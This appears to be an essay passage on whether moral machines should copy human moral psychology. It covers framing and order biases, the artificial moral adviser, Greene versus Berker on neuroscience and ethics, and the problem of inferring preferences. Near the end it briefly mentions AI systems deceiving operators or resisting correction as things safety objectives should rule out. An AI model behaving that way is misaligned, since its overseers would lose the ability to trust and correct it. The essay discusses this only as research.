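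In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different ways of describing the case. This reduced neither the order effects nor the framing effects, which suggests that the philosophers' biases weren't just a result of answering too quickly. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very problems did no better. In 2013 Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich found that whether a dilemma was about "you" or somebody else affected the judgments of both philosophers and other people, but in opposite directions. The most encouraging result for experts comes from a larger study that two philosophers describe in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They tested five biases and found that ethicists were subject to some but had a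 slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that a verdict is unreliable only if the framing is likely to determine it, and that in most experiments it usually doesn't. The psychologist David Mandel has pointed out that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions are not equivalent and preferring one is not a mistake. Researchers also choose difficult cases for these studies, because rewording is unlikely to change many people's minds about easy ones, such as whether a parent may abandon an unwanted baby.

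These are good replies to anyone who thinks moral judgement is worthless, but they are less help to a designer who wants to copy the process behind it. Someone who trains a model on verdicts can show each person the cases in a random order and average out the effect of order. A copy of the process meets one case after another, as a person does, so the order can affect its judgements. Consider the reward learner's rule for updating stored values, with a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting value of 0. An act that earns +10 and then −10 ends with a value of −0.4, while the same rewards in reverse order leave it at +0.4, so order alone determines whether the learner's attitude to the act is negative or positive.

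A designer could correct this, for instance by making the machine judge each case in several wordings and orders and flag any disagreement. But consistency alone does not determine which verdict to keep, since a machine can be consistent by rejecting both the push and the switch or by approving of both.

### Bodily states and the artificial adviser

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) give three human weaknesses as reasons to build software that corrects our judgement instead of copying it: people process information badly, fail to apply their own principles, and often don't act on the judgements they reach. Governments imposed military quarantines for outbreaks of plague in the 1990s, for example, but not for malaria, which killed far more people.

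Part of their case is physiological, and later research has weakened some of it. They cite a 2014 study of 107 married couples in which people with lower blood glucose in the evening stuck more pins into a doll representing their spouse. The proposed explanation for this correlation was that self-control uses glucose as fuel. A 2016 statistical review found little evidence for this idea in the published experiments. In the same year, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 volunteers and found almost no sign of a related effect, in which exercising self-control on one task weakens it on the next.

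Giubilini and Savulescu also link low serotonin function to aggression. When Aaron Duke and colleagues pooled 175 samples in 2013, they found a correlation of only −0.12 between the two, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. Another claim, that the heart drug propranolol reduces implicit racial bias, comes from an experiment with 36 people. The drug did not change their explicit attitudes. A later analysis of 492 studies found that changing people's scores on implicit tests does not reliably change their behaviour.

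The evidence on disgust is mixed. Giubilini and Savulescu say that people who are easily disgusted are more likely to condemn homosexuality, and that correlation has held up. But many psychologists also believed that a passing feeling of disgust, from a bad smell or a bitter drink, makes people harsher about unrelated matters. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 studies in 2015 and found a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. Mental tiredness seems to matter less than expected as well. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined experiments on sacrificial dilemmas with about 14,000 participants and found no significant overall effect of distracting, tiring or hurrying people. (This also weakens one of the main supports for the dual-process account.)

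So the influence of blood sugar and bad smells on moral judgement was exaggerated. Bias is a more serious problem because it persists even when people are well fed and well rested, as the participants who moved the sick girl up the waiting list in Batson's experiment could have been.

The user of the proposed adviser would supply moral criteria, such as concern for animals. The software would then gather relevant facts, rank the options by how well they meet the criteria, and report the ranking. It would tell an environmentalist which bin to use for a paper cup, or a shopper which eggs really are free-range, but it would not advise anyone on when to kill or steal. It is modelled on the "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952, a judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would start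 from each user's own values, within basic limits set by a panel of experts.

Many people do not have a worked-out set of principles, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the software could ask them about particular cases and infer their rules from the answers. Order effects are a problem for this method. If professional philosophers endorse different principles depending on which case they read first, the rules the software infers will also depend on the order of the cases, and it would then apply those rules consistently for years.

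Their treatment of emotion is more persuasive. They argue that emotions replace calculations we have no time for and draw our attention to what matters morally, and that software could do both better. They concede that software cannot replace the emotions by which people approve of a judgement and act on it. An adviser can rely on its user for those, but an artificial moral agent acting on its own needs some other source of motivation, which the designs based on reward and empathy are meant to provide. The adviser therefore does not really compete with those designs.

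Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, worries that an adviser built around the user's own values may mostly agree with the user, when people develop their judgement partly through disagreement with friends and teachers. Giubilini and Savulescu instead expect an adviser to challenge its user. They imagine a utilitarian whose adviser recommends giving away half of their income, and who then either gives a third or starts to doubt utilitarianism. That could happen, but a company that wants to keep its customers has little reason to sell software that makes them feel guilty. People already ask chatbots for moral advice. Richter cites studies in which such advice changed users' judgements, and in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more trustworthy than an expert's.

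### From brain facts to moral conclusions

Even if people's verdicts were perfectly stable and unbiased, it would not follow that they were right. This is an instance of what is usually called Hume's law, the claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The Neuroethics Blog's *What Can Neuroscience Tell Us About Ethics?* notes that the law's scope is unclear but accepts it for strictly deductive arguments.

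The best-known dispute about the gap is between Greene and Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard. Greene had argued that brain research should make us trust verdicts about consequences more than verdicts about rights and duties. In "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009), Berker examined several versions of this argument. The crude version, that emotion is bad and reasoning is good, assumes what it needs to prove, since emotions may well be responding to something important. Another version dismisses gut reactions as rules of thumb, but nobody can say that a rule of thumb leads to errors without already knowing the right answers.

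Berker thought the most promising version of the argument had two premises. The first is that our reaction against pushing the man off the footbridge depends on how close up and personal the harm is. The second is that this makes no moral difference. If both are true, we should not rely on the reaction, because it depends on something irrelevant. But the second premise is a moral judgement that philosophers reach without experiments, and they can test the first by comparing people's verdicts on different cases. The argument therefore does not need the brain scans. Berker added that calculating consequences might also go wrong, by leaving out things that do matter.

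Greene's later research illustrates the point about scans. In 2009 his group used questionnaires to ask people about several versions of the footbridge dilemma. About 31% approved of pushing the man by hand and 33% of pushing him with a pole, but 59% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch on the bridge, and 63% if the switch was somewhere else. These answers are good evidence, obtained without brain scans, that people object to the use of muscular force.

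In reply, Greene accepted that science alone yields no moral conclusions, but argued that it can still let us "trade in difficult 'ought' questions for easier 'ought' questions". If researchers show that race affects juries' decisions in death penalty cases, and we agree that it shouldn't, we can conclude that some of those decisions are wrong. Greene thinks that muscular force, similarly, affects our moral judgements but shouldn't. If a friend phoned from the footbridge to ask for advice, you wouldn't say that the answer depends on whether he could use a switch instead of pushing.

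He also has an argument that relies less on this example. Automatic reactions work well only if evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them by trial and error. It would be a miracle if they gave good answers to problems that nobody had faced before, so in unfamiliar situations we should rely more on deliberate reasoning. In this argument it does matter which mental process produced a verdict, so psychology contributes something that reflection alone cannot.

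Bruni, Mameli and Rini (2014), in *The science of morality and its normative implications*, question what scientists mean by "better" when they claim that knowledge of the brain can lead to better moral judgements. If they mean morally better, the claim rests on another moral judgement that needs its own defence. Greene, for example, wants to keep the belief that muscular force is irrelevant and give up the verdict on the footbridge case. One could just as well keep the verdict and give up the belief, and Greene offers no evidence that most people would prefer his way. If "better" means more useful, for example in reducing conflict, the claim requires evidence that deliberate reasoning has that effect in many different societies, which nobody has provided.

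They find the same difficulty in two other theories. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga hopes to discover a universal ethics built into our brains so that we can live by it more fully. But if we trust this ethics only because it meets its own standards, the argument is circular. Principles that evolved in small bands of hunters may also cause conflict in a modern city. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recommends simple rules of thumb, such as doing what most of your group does. He acknowledges that this rule makes people behave well in a decent society but badly in a racist one.

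Bruni and colleagues are right that brain science cannot supply its own standard. This is a serious problem for any designer who argues that a machine judges well because it judges as the brain does, but not for one who claims only that the machine will judge as people do. Greene's argument about unfamiliar problems is still useful to both, since it indicates where a copied reaction is likely to fail. For example, aversions that a care robot learned on an ordinary ward should probably not decide who gets a ventilator in an epidemic. But that doesn't mean the robot should calculate instead, because its predictions also come from experience and may be just as unreliable in an epidemic.

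### One behaviour, several goals

A designer who can't get a moral standard from the brain might use people's own values instead. People sometimes act against their values, so the designer would have to separate what they really want from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching people is enough to do this.

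They describe a person with two hidden parts. The reward function *R* says how much the person values each option, and the planner *p* turns those values into behaviour, including any biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, or policy, π:

*p*(*R*) = π

The observer has to find two unknowns from one equation. Suppose Tom can give $20 to a sick girl he has seen on television, give it to a fund that will help ten equally sick children, or keep it. He always gives it to the girl. The values below are invented.

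| What Tom may want | Value of girl / fund / keeping it | How he may choose | What would serve him best |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help as many children as possible | 0.1 / 1 / 0 | Multiplies the girl's value by 20 because she is vivid, then takes the highest | Giving to the fund |
| To help this girl in particular | 1 / 0 / 0 | Takes the highest | Giving to the girl |
| To keep children from getting help | −0.1 / −1 / 0 | Multiplies the girl's value by 20, then takes the lowest | Keeping the money |
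| Nothing at all | 0 / 0 / 0 | Gives to the girl whatever the values are | Any of the three |

All four rows predict exactly what Tom does, but a machine that wanted to help him would act differently depending on which it believed. The third row reverses both the values in the first and Tom's way of choosing, so it predicts the same behaviour. Watching him in more situations does not help, since the same reversal works for any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall on some goal that fits the evidence will be at least half the worst possible.

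Scientists normally handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The program for the third row is barely longer than the one for the first, because it only adds two minus signs. The programs for the second and fourth rows are shorter than the one for the first because they don't have to describe a bias. Real biases take much longer to describe than a factor of 20, so choosing the simplest explanation tends to favour ones in which people never make mistakes, or never want anything.

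Yet people work out each other's wishes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions", such as that people do not consistently pursue what they hate, and they think a machine could work out people's wishes with a few of these and plenty of data. That seems right for the bottom two rows of the table, which nobody would take seriously, but it is less reassuring about the first two. Sensible people disagree about whether Tom's special concern for the girl is a bias or part of what he values, and Tom may give different answers depending on how someone asks him.

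In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong considers whether a brain scan could reveal a person's preferences. He imagines that we know every detail of how an agent works except what its parts are for. If we labelled one part "beliefs" and another "preferences", we could often swap the labels and be left with the same diagram. Extra assumptions would help tell them apart, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. A reader suggested in the comments that there may be no such part to find, because preferences are a way of interpreting an agent and not one of its components.

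Scans would at least make the fourth row hard to believe, since the brain's value signals vary with the options available. But suppose Tom's amygdala responds strongly to the girl and hardly at all to the fund. A critic of empathy will say the scan shows the bias, while Tom may say it shows how much he cares about her.

This result is a problem for a designer who wants to keep Tom's values and leave out his mistakes. A designer who copies the whole process would not need to know why Tom gives to the girl, because a complete copy of him would do the same.

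### Copying only the good parts

Most defenders of brain-based design want to copy only some features of human psychology. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) set out a research programme for using neuroscience to make AI safer. They accept that people wage war, favour their own family and race, and are easy to manipulate, and that a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce all this. Copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would not avoid the problem, since the copy might get small physical details wrong or have different experiences. They propose copying particular features instead, including the robustness of human perception and our capacity for cooperation and for understanding other minds.

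They expect this to be easier for someone who studies what problem the brain solves, or what procedure it uses, than for someone who simulates individual neurons, where good and bad features are mixed together. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one of the programme's authors writes, "We don't have to import brains wholesale." The essay acknowledges that researchers still poorly understand many of the abilities most relevant to safety, including how people simulate each other's minds to cooperate.

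In the doctoral thesis *In View of Ourselves* (University of Notre Dame), Schieman (2022) defends a similar position for moral machines. Schieman thinks machine ethics has neglected neuroscience, which could suggest better designs and ways of solving hard problems. But human moral thinking does not guarantee right conduct, and Schieman warns against building machines that copy biology so closely that they share our failings. Neuroscience should inform how a machine carries out particular functions, but should not be the model for the whole machine.

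Selecting what to copy from the brain works well where there is a test that does not depend on the brain. Noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. Everyone agrees that the right answer is "chihuahua", so if an engineer borrows something from the visual system and the errors stop, the borrowing has worked. Mentalising is nearly as clear, because Bob either believes that the espresso machine is in the dining room or he doesn't. In such cases the test sets the engineer's goal, and the brain model may still suggest how to reach it.

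To set moral weights, such as how averse a machine should be to pushing someone or how much more it should care about the patient in front of it than about a stranger, the designer needs a standard for moral judgement itself. Mineault and colleagues say that "well-defined safety objectives" and evidence should guide the selection. Such objectives can rule out deceiving operators or resisting correction, but they don't settle whether Tom should give to the girl or the fund. A designer with a standard detailed enough to answer every such question could train the machine on it directly, and copying the brain would be at most a convenience.

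In practice nobody has such a standard, and designers may not need one, because people can recognise some errors without a complete theory. Most would agree that a verdict should not depend on a defendant's race, or on whether the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost. A designer could start with a brain-like system, remove the errors that nearly everyone recognises and keep the rest. This is the best case for selective copying, and the brain model would still be useful because it would supply answers in cases that the agreed corrections do not cover. However, those are also the cases where there is least reason to think that the human answer is right.

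Good and bad features may also be hard to separate. Byrnes traces both norm-following and status-seeking to one drive. Similarly, if a designer decided that Tom's factor of 20 was a bias and built a care robot without it, the robot would have no special concern for the patient it can see. It might leave an old man halfway through his lunch whenever it calculated that it could do slightly more good on another floor. Many families would want some of the bias back, and the brain evidence doesn't show how much.

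Richter doubts that either written rules or brain-like learning can solve this problem. One example is a robot that must fetch milk while babies cry along the way. It learned from records of human behaviour to stop and attend to them. Richter argues that training reinforced what people already did but gave the robot no way to judge whether they were right. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, add that whoever decides what to reward has already applied a moral theory.

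Richter holds that moral claims belong to social practices of giving and challenging reasons, and that moral competence is the ability to take part in them. Taking part means clarifying what a word such as "harm" means, judging which principle suits a context, and comparing cases to see whether they differ in ways that matter. For example, a proposal to save money by denying old people expensive treatment may seem less sensible once someone asks whether its supporters would accept it if they did not know their own age. Richter allows that language models might be able to join in such exchanges, though current ones lack a proper theoretical basis.

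This is a plausible account of where a standard could come from, since it does not rely on the brain to validate its own judgements. But people have used social practices to defend slavery as well as to abolish it, and Richter offers no criteria for telling a good exchange of reasons from a bad one. Richter also says designers need observable signs of moral competence before they can look for it in a machine, but leaves identifying those signs to later research. Even if a machine learned to answer objections, its designers would still have to decide when an objection should change its verdict, because people who argue well are not always right.
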